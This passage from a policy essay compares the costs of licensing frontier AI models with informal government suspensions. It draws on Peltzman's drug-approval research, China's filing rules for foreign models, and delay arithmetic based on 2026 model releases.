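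More recent evidence also favors speed. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell after a 2017 law on fees for generic drugs. It concludes that easier entry discouraged some innovation but benefited consumers overall. It also finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

Peltzman's percentage does not apply to AI, partly because a model does not need years of human trials. The AI proposals also focus on whether a model is dangerous, and mostly don't require proof that it is useful, which was the main new requirement for drugs in 1962. The benefits he measured were largely money that patients did not waste, so we can learn little from his result about a rule meant to prevent mass casualties.

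His method does expose a problem that an AI agency would also face. The damage is visible when a regulator approves something harmful, but nobody can identify the people who would have bought a product that was never built. An official who worries about blame will therefore tend to refuse or delay approval, and would be slow to let a suspended model return.

Most of the AI products missing from the Chinese market are foreign. Beijing approved its first large model from a foreign-owned company only in November 2025, more than two years after the rules took effect. The product was a virtual assistant for Mercedes-Benz drivers, built on a model from Douyin, the Chinese sister company of TikTok, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Sabio warns foreign companies that an overseas model may be unable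 to meet the requirements. American developers have other reasons to stay out of China, including their own government's policies, so the rules explain only part of their absence.

### Weighing the costs against the harm

Suppose, for illustration, that licensing cost Americans $10 billion a year in delays, compliance and missing products. To pay for itself, it would have to prevent ten accidents a year costing $1 billion each, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage. If the harm were a $1 trillion disaster, licensing would only have to lower the yearly chance of one by one percentage point.

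People who agree on how much delay licensing would cause can still disagree about whether it is worthwhile, because they differ on how likely the worst disasters are and how often a review would prevent one. The Fable 5 case gives some reason to doubt how effective reviews would be, since the government had reportedly cleared the model before its release.

Supporters of licensing also argue that clear rules would do less harm than sudden orders. A planned delay is less disruptive, because customers don't build tools on a model they can't yet buy. But a licensing delay would apply to every model. Epoch's table lists seven models that Anthropic released between February 5 and July 24, 2026. If each had waited 45 days for a license, the delays would have totaled 315 days, compared with 19 for the suspension of Fable 5. Licensing would have done less harm overall only if a day of sudden suspension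 was more than about 17 times as harmful as a day of planned waiting.

The comparison is a little unfair to licensing, because the informal system can also delay releases. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, reportedly after the administration asked it to restrict access, and Epoch dates the model's release to July 9. If officials had held back each of Anthropic's seven models for the same 13 days, the delays would total 110 days, including the suspension, or about a third of the delay under a 45-day license.

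A license that let models go on sale after two weeks would delay them about as long as the informal system does and give developers more certainty, though two weeks allows only a shallow review. Lawmakers could give developers much of that certainty by setting criteria and deadlines for suspensions alone, without delaying models that nobody has a reason to stop.
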